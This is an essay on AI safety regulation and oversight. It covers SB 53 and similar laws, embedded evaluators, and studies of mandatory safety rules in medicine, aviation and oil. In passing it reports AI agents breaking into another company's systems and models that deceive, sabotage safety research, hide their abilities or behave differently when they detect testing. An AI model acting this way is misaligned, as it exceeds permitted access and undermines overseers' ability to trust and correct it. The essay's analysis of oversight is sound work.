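California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The bill's full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

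The words "comply with" give a company's own promises legal force. Suppose a framework states that the head of evaluations will sign the test results for every model before release, and a team skips the signature to launch on time. In 2025 that was mostly an internal matter. Now the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Skipping the signature would probably not be a violation if the framework had said "should" instead of "will".

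SB 53 lists ten topics a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of model weights and risks from internal use, but it doesn't set how strict the framework must be. A company with lax thresholds can obey the law by describing them honestly and keeping to them. It must also describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire any. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

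The law does make it harder to weaken a promise quietly. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under this rule, Google DeepMind would have had to explain publicly why it weakened its promise about updating safety cases, if the change counted as material. The law also bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

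Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, and the state may never learn of a breach. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the Attorney General has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion.

Companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, its developer would usually have to report this only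 if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

The penalty is also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Delaying a major launch by a week could easily cost more. Bad publicity and a long lawsuit may deter companies more than the fine.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's SB 53 as a first step. It argues that governments that regulate too early risk entrenching ineffective policies, while those that wait leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the state evidence for later laws. More than a year after California enacted the law, the report still treats some basic questions as open, including which companies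 the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also calls for the state to get better information about serious incidents.

One of the report's 13 authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which illustrates how few people in this field have no connection to the companies. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is harsher, concluding that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions" where catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance.

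### Other laws and a voluntary accord

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's SB 53. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), all three laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, so a company could not avoid them by moving its headquarters. Illinois was the first to require audits, which fill the largest gap in SB 53 because an auditor can look for breaches without waiting for a leak. However, the first audits are not due until 2028.

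The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies more of what a framework must contain. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the binding duties in the EU's AI Act, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must define risk tiers based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond what current models can do, and the company must estimate when its models will reach it. A framework that only promised to watch for "meaningful uplift" would be unlikely to meet these requirements.

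| Instrument | Date | What it asks of developers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | A framework with measurable risk tiers before a model goes on the market | A way of showing compliance with binding law |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and comply with it | The Attorney General can sue; no required audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted December 2025; in force from January 2027 | Publish and follow a detailed framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | No required audit |
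| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | Duties similar to California's | An independent audit every year |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Internal controls, an oversight team and a board committee | An outside auditor or evaluator; no legal penalty |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an agreement between President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or specify a testing method.

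A company could use the accord to write mandatory rules for its staff, but the accord is much closer to advisory guidance for the company itself, because no authority can punish the company for departing from the text.

### Would lawyers write "may"?

Once a company can be fined for breaking a promise, it has a reason to promise less. A lawyer who reads "we will pause training if a model crosses this threshold" sees a possible lawsuit and suggests "we may pause". SB 53 makes this worse by exposing the companies that promise the most to the most legal risk. A developer that keeps 48 of its 50 firm promises has broken the law twice, and could have avoided both violations by making no firm promises. The SaferAI study had already found a lot of discretionary wording before the law took effect.

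It's hard to show that any company has weakened its policy for this reason. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy looks suspicious because it came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky had started arguing for the change before California enacted the law, and he gave other reasons for it.

Companies also limit their exposure by writing a separate document for the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains the "foundation" of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that Anthropic will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real".

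Having two documents lets a company try out a strict new rule in its voluntary policy without risking a lawsuit if the rule turns out to be unworkable. But customers and employees may rely on promises in the voluntary policy that the state can't enforce.

The state may be able to enforce these policies. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", a term the law defines broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could argue that the Preparedness Framework fits this definition whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI could reply that it published another document to satisfy the law. Even if a court agreed with OpenAI, the ban on misleading statements would still apply, so the company could be penalised for claiming to run tests that it was skipping.

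METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a document written for regulators might contain. METR marked which passages come from the EU Code and which from SB 53. Some of the sample rules are fairly precise, such as a quick check of a model's capabilities each time effective compute doubles. But METR says it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company could follow it faithfully and still be unsafe. METR also says it wouldn't recommend this text if regulation didn't require it.

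The most promising remedy is for the law to set minimum requirements, so that a company gains nothing by softening the wording of its own policy. On 18 November, experts advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). However, officials would then have to decide which tests are good enough, which is difficult when tests can become uninformative within a few years, as Anthropic found with its own biology tests.

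### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over one OpenAI model shows how much depends on who interprets a rule. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as having "High" hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. In its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI called this a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and said it was "activating the associated safeguards".

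OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special protections against models that deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities, Fortune (2026) reported. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before releasing the model, and claimed that the company had therefore broken California's law.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra protections only if a model has high hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had tried to clarify this in the safety report it published with the model.

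OpenAI may well be right about what it meant, but an outsider can't easily tell a clarification from a new exception when the company publishes it on the same day as the release it permits. If the Attorney General sued, a judge would have to choose between the two readings. The Midas Project can't bring that case. SB 53's good-faith exception would offer OpenAI limited help, because it covers misleading statements and not a failure to comply.

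The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Safety experts suggested that the company might already have crossed its own red lines, and Fortune (2026) reported renewed doubts about the same safeguards.

OpenAI could have avoided much of this dispute by defining long-range autonomy precisely in the framework, for example as completing a certain kind of task without help for a certain number of hours. Alternatively, a regulator could rule on unclear wording before a release, much as companies sometimes ask a tax authority how it will treat a transaction. A ruling would take time, but the regulator would have no stake in the launch.

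### What outside reviewers can see

Most outside checks on developers are still voluntary. Anthropic's annual outside review is limited to procedure, but METR has looked more closely at the company's conclusions about risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 Risk Report. METR also received answers to more than two dozen questions. Such a reviewer still depends on the company to answer truthfully, and may not know which questions to ask.

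Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company and can examine its work firsthand. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to using them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Anthropic has given six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks.

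OpenAI began with a smaller trial between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher. OpenAI's staff accompanied them, and the devices they used never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

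In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that they lack the employee-level access Altman had promised.

The evaluators' terms differ a good deal, particularly on what they may tell the public.

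| Evaluator | What it can see | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow review | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much like a member of the risk team | Anthropic can ask for removals only in narrow categories; METR may explain what was removed |
| METR and Redwood in OpenAI's summer trial | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose that it had |
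| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is better than silence, but the rule still gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that an embedded evaluator is best placed to collect, such as an engineer's remark that her team had skipped a test.

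Who pays the evaluator also matters. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and will fund its work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

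California has started to regulate AI auditors' independence. Two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September, SB 813 and AB 1405, set standards for people who audit AI companies' compliance with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or take a job where a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic could be hard to reconcile with that rule if its evaluation counted as such an audit. But neither law requires AI companies to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

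None of the evaluators' reported terms give them the right to stop a training run or a release. They can ask the company to stop, and they can publish their concerns later. A report published four months after a launch is too late to stop it, though the team might be more careful if it knew that somebody would read its messages.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a three-part test of accountability that helps to explain the gap. An outside body must be able to observe what an organisation does, make it justify its conduct and impose consequences. Embedded evaluators mainly do the first. Rost rates US medical device regulation as strong on all three, partly because the Food and Drug Administration can order recalls and withdraw a device's authorisation. These ratings are one person's judgement. Rost also warns that some recent AI models can detect testing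 and change their behaviour, so even an inspector with full access and legal powers could be misled.

### Who could order a company to stop

Several proposals would give a government the power that evaluators lack. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, would require audits and let officials license the auditors. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Newsom's advisers want California to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam noted in *United States*.

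Amodei set out five principles for legislation in the essay announcing Anthropic's training delay. They cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and the overall pace of development. Under them, the government could block models that failed independent tests, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, as summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

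That wait would be at least four times the 14 days that Anthropic is trying on its own. The difference fits the argument about competitors, since a company can accept a longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too. But Anthropic already follows some version of several of these rules, so it would have less to change than its rivals.

Amodei also opposes using a federal law to stop states from going further in most areas, and he doesn't think obeying safety rules should protect a company from lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but he doubts that the required risk reports would have much effect, because he can't see how to specify one that a determined company couldn't game. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks the whole approach is too weak and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

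Giving an official the power to stop a company also moves the discretion from the company to that official. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend dangerous work but, as far as WLRN's summary shows, would not require it. In September, the president, who appoints the secretary, called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". A developer could break a mandatory rule, admit it and carry on if the only official able to stop it chose not to. Legislators could reduce this risk by specifying what evidence obliges the official to act, or by letting a court order a suspension when the official won't.

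## Whether marking a rule as mandatory reduces skipped steps

Supporters of short lists, technical controls and outside enforcement disagree about who or what should enforce safety rules, but they all want some rules to be mandatory. Supporters of judgement doubt that marking a rule as mandatory achieves much. Hospitals, airlines and oil companies have had mandatory rules for decades, and their records contain some evidence for each side.

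Marking a rule as mandatory is worthwhile only if it makes staff skip the step less often and the step prevents harm. Researchers have usually measured one of these and assumed the other. A hospital could persuade every surgeon to complete a form that protects nobody, or deaths there could fall for reasons unrelated to its rules. Even a clear result from surgery or drilling might not hold for people who train AI models.

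### Whether people skip fewer steps

The ideal experiment would randomly tell half the teams that a safety step is mandatory and the other half that the same step is recommended, then count how often each half skips it. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published on red rules, Life-Saving Rules, landing rules or surgical checklists. The Pennsylvania drug trial was randomised, but it tested a computer block, which works even if the doctor doesn't know the rule.

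The nearest thing to a comparison of labels comes from a set of standards for treating pain, in which experts marked 10 standards as essential and 29 as recommended. Eight hospitals assessed their own compliance, which was 90% for the essential standards and about 78% for the recommended ones, according to *Pain Standards for Accredited Healthcare Organizations (ACDON Project)*.

Supporters of mandatory rules would expect that gap, but the label may not have caused it. Experts are likely to call a practice essential when most competent hospitals already follow it. The hospitals also assessed themselves, and a manager who has to admit a failure would probably rather admit missing a recommended standard than an essential one. The standards they missed most often included measures against staff burnout, which a busy hospital will find hard to provide whichever label the experts give them.

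*Effect of an Office-Based Surgical Safety System on Patient Outcomes* is more useful because its researchers directly counted how often staff skipped a step. Surgical staff marked the site and side of the operation in 69.9% of cases before they began using a checklist and in 97.8% afterwards.

This is a large improvement, but the study was small, with 219 operations before the change and 184 after it, and had no comparison group. A checklist reminds people as well as instructing them, so if staff had been forgetting to mark the site, an optional one might have worked just as well. Making the checklist mandatory would matter more if they had been choosing not to mark it. On average, staff completed only 87% of the items on each list.

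Other hospital staff also report that routine checks are sometimes skipped. *Reducing work pressure and IT problems and facilitating IT integration* surveyed 95 people involved in surgery about "stop moments", when the whole team pauses to check that it is safe to continue. Of those who responded, 65% said these pauses were fully integrated into their hospital's routine, but 69% said staff sometimes skipped them, so many must have said both. The obstacles included difficulty getting the whole team together, colleagues who set a bad example, and hospitals that never evaluated whether the checks made patients safer.

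There is very little research on red rules, which require work to stop at once if they are broken. In a dissertation at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, Lisa Jones surveyed hospitals with and without red rules. She found no statistically significant differences in how staff viewed safety, how often they reported incidents or whether they expected punishment for mistakes. She described her study as the first quantitative one on how red rules affect safety culture.

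Her result is disappointing for supporters of a short list, but it doesn't refute them, because she measured attitudes and reports, not skipped steps. Nurses could check every wristband without feeling any differently about safety. A rule's successes can also go unreported. *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces* reports that when Romanian hospital staff noticed a mismatch and stopped, the prevented error "never entered the incident system". A study can also find no significant difference because it is too small to detect one.

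Jones also found no significant difference in the reporting of mistakes between hospitals with red rules and those without. This equally challenges critics who expect the threat of discipline to scare staff out of reporting them.

### The landing rule that most pilots break

Airlines make it mandatory for pilots to "go around" (abandon the landing, climb away and try again) if their approach to a runway is unstable, but pilots hardly ever do. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast, descending too quickly or not yet set up for landing when it passes a certain height.

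About 96% of approaches are stable, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). When an approach is unstable, pilots go around only about 3% of the time. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and pilots would go around in about 12 of those and continue towards the runway in the rest.

Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, investigated the problem for the foundation. Most organisations that tracked compliance told them privately that the rate was between 3% and 5% and had been for a long time. A couple of airlines said their pilots complied nearly every time. These claims were off the record, but if they are true, pilots can follow the rule, and it would be useful to know what those airlines did differently.

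The figures show that calling a go-around mandatory isn't enough to ensure that pilots do it. The label may still make a difference, but nobody knows how often pilots would go around if airlines only recommended it.

To find out why pilots continue, the researchers surveyed them about their own flights. They chose pilots who had made both a go-around and a landing from an unstable approach in the previous five years, and randomly assigned each to describe one or the other. This made it less likely that the two groups were different kinds of pilot.

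Pilots who described a go-around rated the risk at 4.2 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.4 among those who described continuing. Those who went around may have judged the danger better at the time, but a pilot who has landed safely is also likely to remember the approach as less dangerous than it was. Colleagues also seem to have influenced the decision. Among pilots who described going around, 56% remembered somebody prompting the crew to do it, compared with 13% of those who described continuing.

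About half the pilots in each group said that their company reprimanded pilots for landing from an unstable approach, so the prospect of a reprimand did not distinguish the two groups. Pilots who had continued tended to regret it, but they also thought their company's criteria for going around were unrealistic.

They may be right, because go-arounds are risky too. Crews reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous result, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. At that rate, if all 388 aircraft that continued had gone around instead, about 39 would have had such a result. Perfect compliance would be worthwhile only if it prevented more harm than the extra go-arounds caused.

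Blajev and Curtis's estimate of how many accidents going around could prevent looks too high. Approach and landing account for about 65% of all accidents, and a decision to go around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway. Blajev and Curtis multiply these figures to conclude that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents, but this applies the figure for runway excursions to every kind of approach and landing accident.

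*Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, lists unstable approaches as a factor in only 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a landing can also go wrong after a stable approach.

In some of their recommendations, Blajev and Curtis leave room for judgement. They want criteria that pilots find realistic and can adjust within limits. For example, an airline might require a go-around if the aircraft hasn't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. Before descending, the crew could agree to allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway, provided they had a set amount of runway to spare, but they would have to keep to seven on a short, wet one.

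The crew would make that decision early, as NASA's planners did before Apollo flights, rather than in the last seconds before landing. Curtis also described a looser version to Premium on Safety (2020), in which pilots slightly outside the guidance may continue if they reasonably expect to be within it at the next checkpoint. This version leaves more to the pilots' judgement when they most want to land.

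Blajev and Curtis think automatic alerts could be the most effective single measure, partly because a junior pilot may be reluctant to challenge a captain. They also want managers to set compliance targets and follow up on every unstable landing without punishing the crew. These proposals are based on a survey, and the project's review committee wanted an operational trial before the foundation changed its guidelines.

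### Whether doing the step prevents harm

Surgical checklists provide the best evidence on harm, because many hospitals have adopted much the same list. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items across three stages of an operation. Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients treated before and after several hospitals introduced it. Deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%, according to a summary in *Surgical checklists*.

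Urbach and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison in the Canadian province of Ontario, where checklists were mandatory. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports that deaths there fell by 8.5%, compared with 47% in the earlier result. The Ontario change was not statistically significant, so the true effect could have been zero.

A likely explanation is that a government can require a checklist more easily than it can make a surgical team use it well. Hospitals in a study have researchers watching and usually some enthusiasm for the checklist, but many of Ontario's hospitals may have had neither. This is a warning for supporters of outside enforcement, because staff can tick every box on a mandatory form without talking to one another.

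Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room to improve. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* suggests that the checklist may help most where care is not yet at a high standard. The Chilean hospital in that study had high standards for its country, but patients' odds of dying were almost 30% lower after it adopted the checklist.

Neither the hospital study nor the Ontario study had a control group, so in either one, a general trend could look like an effect of the checklist. Scottish researchers reduced this problem by also looking at patients who did not have surgery (Ramsay et al., 2019). *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers more than five million patients admitted between 2000 and 2014, and reports that the checklist was associated with a 36.6% fall in deaths among surgical patients, with no similar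 improvement among the others.

This makes a hospital-wide change, such as healthier patients or better nursing, a less likely explanation for the fall. It doesn't rule out changes that affected only surgery, such as better techniques. The checklist was also part of a larger national safety programme.

The Scottish death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the programme, 0.069 points a year while hospitals introduced it, and 0.019 points a year afterwards. The attention that surrounds a new rule may have caused part of the faster fall during the introduction, or hospitals may have made the easiest improvements first.

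Results elsewhere vary widely. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. The organisers of a checklist programme in South Carolina concluded that surgical teams had to change their behaviour and that a list alone would not achieve this. They offered hospitals a voluntary twelve-part programme, described in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, and each hospital that joined set up a leadership team of clinicians and executives.

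### Shell's fall in deaths

Supporters of a short list of mandatory rules often cite Shell. JPT's *Safety* (2017) reports that deaths at the company had fallen 75% since it introduced its 12 Life-Saving Rules in 2009. The author was the executive director of IOGP, which promotes such rules, so he was not neutral.

Groeneweg and van Dijk (2011), in *Is de slingerbeweging te ver doorgeslagen*, give figures for the early years. Deaths at Shell averaged 31 a year from 2004 to 2008 and 16 a year in 2009 and 2010. Van Dijk worked for Shell, but both authors were fairly candid about the article's limits and thought it was too early to judge long-term effects.

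Deaths halved, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the rules caused the drop. The rules took effect on 1 July 2009, so a quarter of the "after" period came before they were in force. The company also adopted them because its leaders were worried about deaths in late 2008. Fatal accidents vary a lot from year to year, so a company that acts after a bad spell will often see an improvement whatever it does.

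The number of deaths can also fall while the death rate rises, if people work fewer hours. ISHN's *Oil industry fatality data shows need for “Life-Saving Rules”* (2017) reports that deaths among IOGP's members fell from 54 in 2015 to 50 in 2016, but hours worked fell by 22%, so the death rate rose by 19%.

Finally, Shell's lost-time injuries, those serious enough to keep someone off work, fell by 35% over the period in which deaths fell by 75%. The rules may have made workers more careful in general, or a broader safety effort may have reduced both. Comparing deaths from the dangers on Shell's list with deaths from other dangers would help separate these explanations. Comparing Shell with similar companies that had no such list would help more.

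How safe Shell's later record looks depends heavily on which years are compared. Shell's *Our approach to safety* reports 1.0 deaths per 100 million working hours in 2011, 0.4 in 2018, 1.4 in 2019 and none in 2020. Seven people died in 2019, according to Shell's *Managing safety*, still far fewer than 31, but the rate was the highest in at least nine years. The zero in 2020 came during the pandemic, when the company did less high-risk work.

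In 2020, Shell concluded that its rules and other safety tools had helped but had not "sustainably" eliminated deaths. It blamed most of the deaths in the previous five years on the way people, culture, equipment and work systems interacted. Shell later reported that many of its most serious incidents came under the industry's "Line of Fire" rule, which had no equivalent among Shell's original 12 rules.

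### Deaths that rules might have prevented

IOGP thinks its nine rules might have prevented 376 deaths from 2008 to 2017. This is weaker evidence than Shell's record, because IOGP decided which deaths involved a rule after the deaths occurred.

To tell whether breaking rules makes fatal accidents more likely, investigators need to know how often workers also break rules on jobs that end safely. If investigators find a broken rule in 80 of 100 fatal accidents, but workers also break a rule in 80 of every 100 safe jobs, then broken rules are no more common before deaths than on safe jobs. Investigators look hard for a breach after someone dies, but they rarely examine a job on which nothing happened.

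The count is also partly circular, since IOGP chose the nine rules by studying the same ten years of deaths, so the rules naturally fit them. For most of that decade, IOGP also had an earlier list of 18 rules. Many of the 376 people may have worked for companies that had told them to follow a similar rule, so the count could equally well reflect how often such rules fail.

If the rules were working, the share of deaths that involve them should fall as workers stopped breaking them. IOGP linked more than 70% of deaths to its rules in 2015 and 58% of fatal incidents in 2016. HSE Now's *IOGP Safety Report Shows Reduction in Fatal Accidents* reports a share of at least 85% of fatal incidents in 2018. These figures don't show a steady decline, but they can't show that the rules failed either, because they mix deaths with incidents, IOGP had revised the list by 2018, and not every company had adopted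 it.

People in the industry have also had doubts. In *Golden safety rules*, Fraser and Colgan (2017) asked whether companies were right to believe that such rules keep workers safe. According to the podcast The Safety of Work, they consulted companies that loved the rules, others that had tried and disliked them, and some that had never wanted them. Many of the companies with such rules had come to think that a broader system for managing critical risks was better.

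### What separates the successes from the failures

Shell and the airlines had very different experiences with mandatory rules, and the two programmes differed in at least four ways.

| | Shell's Life-Saving Rules | Airlines' go-around rules |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Penalties up to dismissal, after an investigation | About half of pilots say their company reprimands them for a breach |
| Training | Nearly 500,000 people in three months | Training covers many of the difficulties of going around poorly |
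| Ease | Many steps take seconds, such as fastening a seat belt | The crew must give up a landing that will probably go well |
| Agreement | Shell tried to persuade workers that breaking the rules doesn't help the company | Many pilots think the criteria are unrealistic |
| Result | Deaths roughly halved, but no compliance rate is available | About 3% compliance |

Two programmes that differ in so many ways can't show which difference mattered most. Other details in the research give some clues.

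Enforcement probably works best when people see it happen. Groeneweg and van Dijk write that Shell disciplined relatively few people, but stories about those cases spread and became "urban legends" that convinced staff the company was serious. Among pilots, by contrast, those who expected a reprimand were about as likely to be describing a time they broke the rule as a go-around (an abandoned landing).

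Workers sometimes skip even easy steps. Between July 2009 and December 2010, speeding and using a phone while driving made up 29% of the breaches that Shell recorded, and unfastened seat belts another 18%. Skipped gas tests made up only 0.7%. That doesn't mean workers were more careful about gas, because they drive far more often than they test for it, and a colleague can easily see an unfastened belt. To tell how often staff skip a step, a company needs to know how often they should have taken it.

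Agreement with the rule may matter as much as enforcement. *Effects of Nurses' Perceptions of Patient Safety Rules and Procedures* found that nurses who thought well of their hospital's safety rules performed better on safety, particularly where staff discussed errors and supported one another. The causation could be reversed, since careful nurses may be more likely to approve of safety rules. The finding does fit the go-around survey, in which many pilots broke a rule they thought unrealistic.

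The research behind Shell's rules suggests another way a mandatory label can help. Hudson and Hudson (2010) studied more than 300 fatal accidents at the company. Groeneweg and van Dijk report that most of the violations were unintentional, forced by the situation or meant to benefit the company. Managers were especially likely to break a rule because they thought doing so would help the company. A worker who takes a shortcut to keep a project on time may stop if the company makes clear that it would rather finish late than have the rule broken.

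On this explanation, the label helps modestly by making clear to staff what the company wants when safety and speed conflict. This works only if the company means it. Shell, for example, had to accept that a driver without a proper journey plan would not set off, no matter how much the delay cost.

### Precise and vague wording

A company can call a rule mandatory and still word it vaguely, so the effect of precision needs separate study. *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance* (Boussalis, Feldman and Smith, 2018) describes an experiment designed for this, which independently varied whether instructions were specific, whether someone monitored the participants, and whether the instructions appealed to good faith, giving eight combinations.

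They predicted that specific instructions combined with monitoring would increase compliance but harm performance and trust. They expected specific instructions with an appeal to good faith to show people what to aim for and make them feel more committed.

These were hypotheses to test, but they identify a danger that counting skipped steps would miss. Suppose an AI developer gives a tester a precise list of 20 checks and monitors whether she completes them. She may do all 20 and ignore a worrying answer that none of them covers. If the developer instead asks her in good faith to find out whether the model is dangerous, and suggests the same 20 checks as a minimum, she may look further. Supporters of judgement would count the first arrangement as a failure, even though supporters of a short list would count it as a success.

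### A trial at an AI developer

There appears to be no published controlled study of whether staff at an AI developer skip fewer safety steps when a rule is mandatory. Any answer therefore has to rely on evidence from other industries, which applies to some of a developer's rules better than others.

Getting a second person to approve a copy of a model's weights is like fastening a seat belt. It is quick, the rule is clear, and few people would object to it in principle. Cancelling a launch after a bad test result is more like a pilot abandoning a landing. It is rare and expensive, and the people involved have spent months preparing to launch. A developer that has had no trouble with the approval rule shouldn't assume that staff will obey a rule to cancel a launch.

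Pilots who continued an unstable approach mostly described the landing as normal. Similarly, a team at an AI developer that skips a test for dangerous capabilities will usually have a normal launch, and may wrongly conclude that the test was unnecessary. But a developer's computers can record whether staff took many of the steps, which is an advantage over most hospitals.

A developer could use those records to run a proper trial. It should start with a step that matters but is not vital, such as a second person's review of each new training environment. It would randomly assign its research teams to one of five arrangements:

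- The company recommends the review.
- The review is mandatory, with no other change.
- The review is mandatory, and only a safety officer outside the team can grant a waiver.
- The review is mandatory, and software blocks training until someone has signed it.
- The review is mandatory, and an outside evaluator sees a list of every skipped review.

Everyone on a team should get the same version of the rule, mandatory or recommended, because colleagues would talk and copy one another. Suppose teams skip 20% of reviews when the developer only recommends them, and the developer wants to know whether a mandatory label halves that. If reviews were independent, it would need about 200 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more in practice because members of a team share habits. A large developer could probably get enough reviews from training environments,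 but not from major model releases.

The developer would also have to measure the quality of the reviews, because staff who sign without looking would complete every review but miss most flaws. It could plant a known flaw in some of the environments, such as a task that rewards a model for cheating, and count how many the reviewers caught. It would remove the planted flaws before training began.

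The results could distinguish between the four views. If the label alone worked nearly as well as the software, a short list would be enough for steps of this kind. If only the software reduced skipping, that would strengthen the case for technical controls. A large improvement in the group with an outside evaluator would support outside enforcement. If mandatory reviews were more frequent but caught fewer flaws than voluntary ones, supporters of judgement would have the better argument.

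The company should decide in advance what would make it stop the trial, in case one of the arrangements does unexpected harm, as the computer block in Pennsylvania seemed likely to. It should also run the trial for at least a year, because the Scottish results suggest that a rule may have its largest effect while it is new. Catastrophes are too rare for a trial of this size to measure, so the company would have to use the number of planted flaws that reviewers missed as a proxy for harm.

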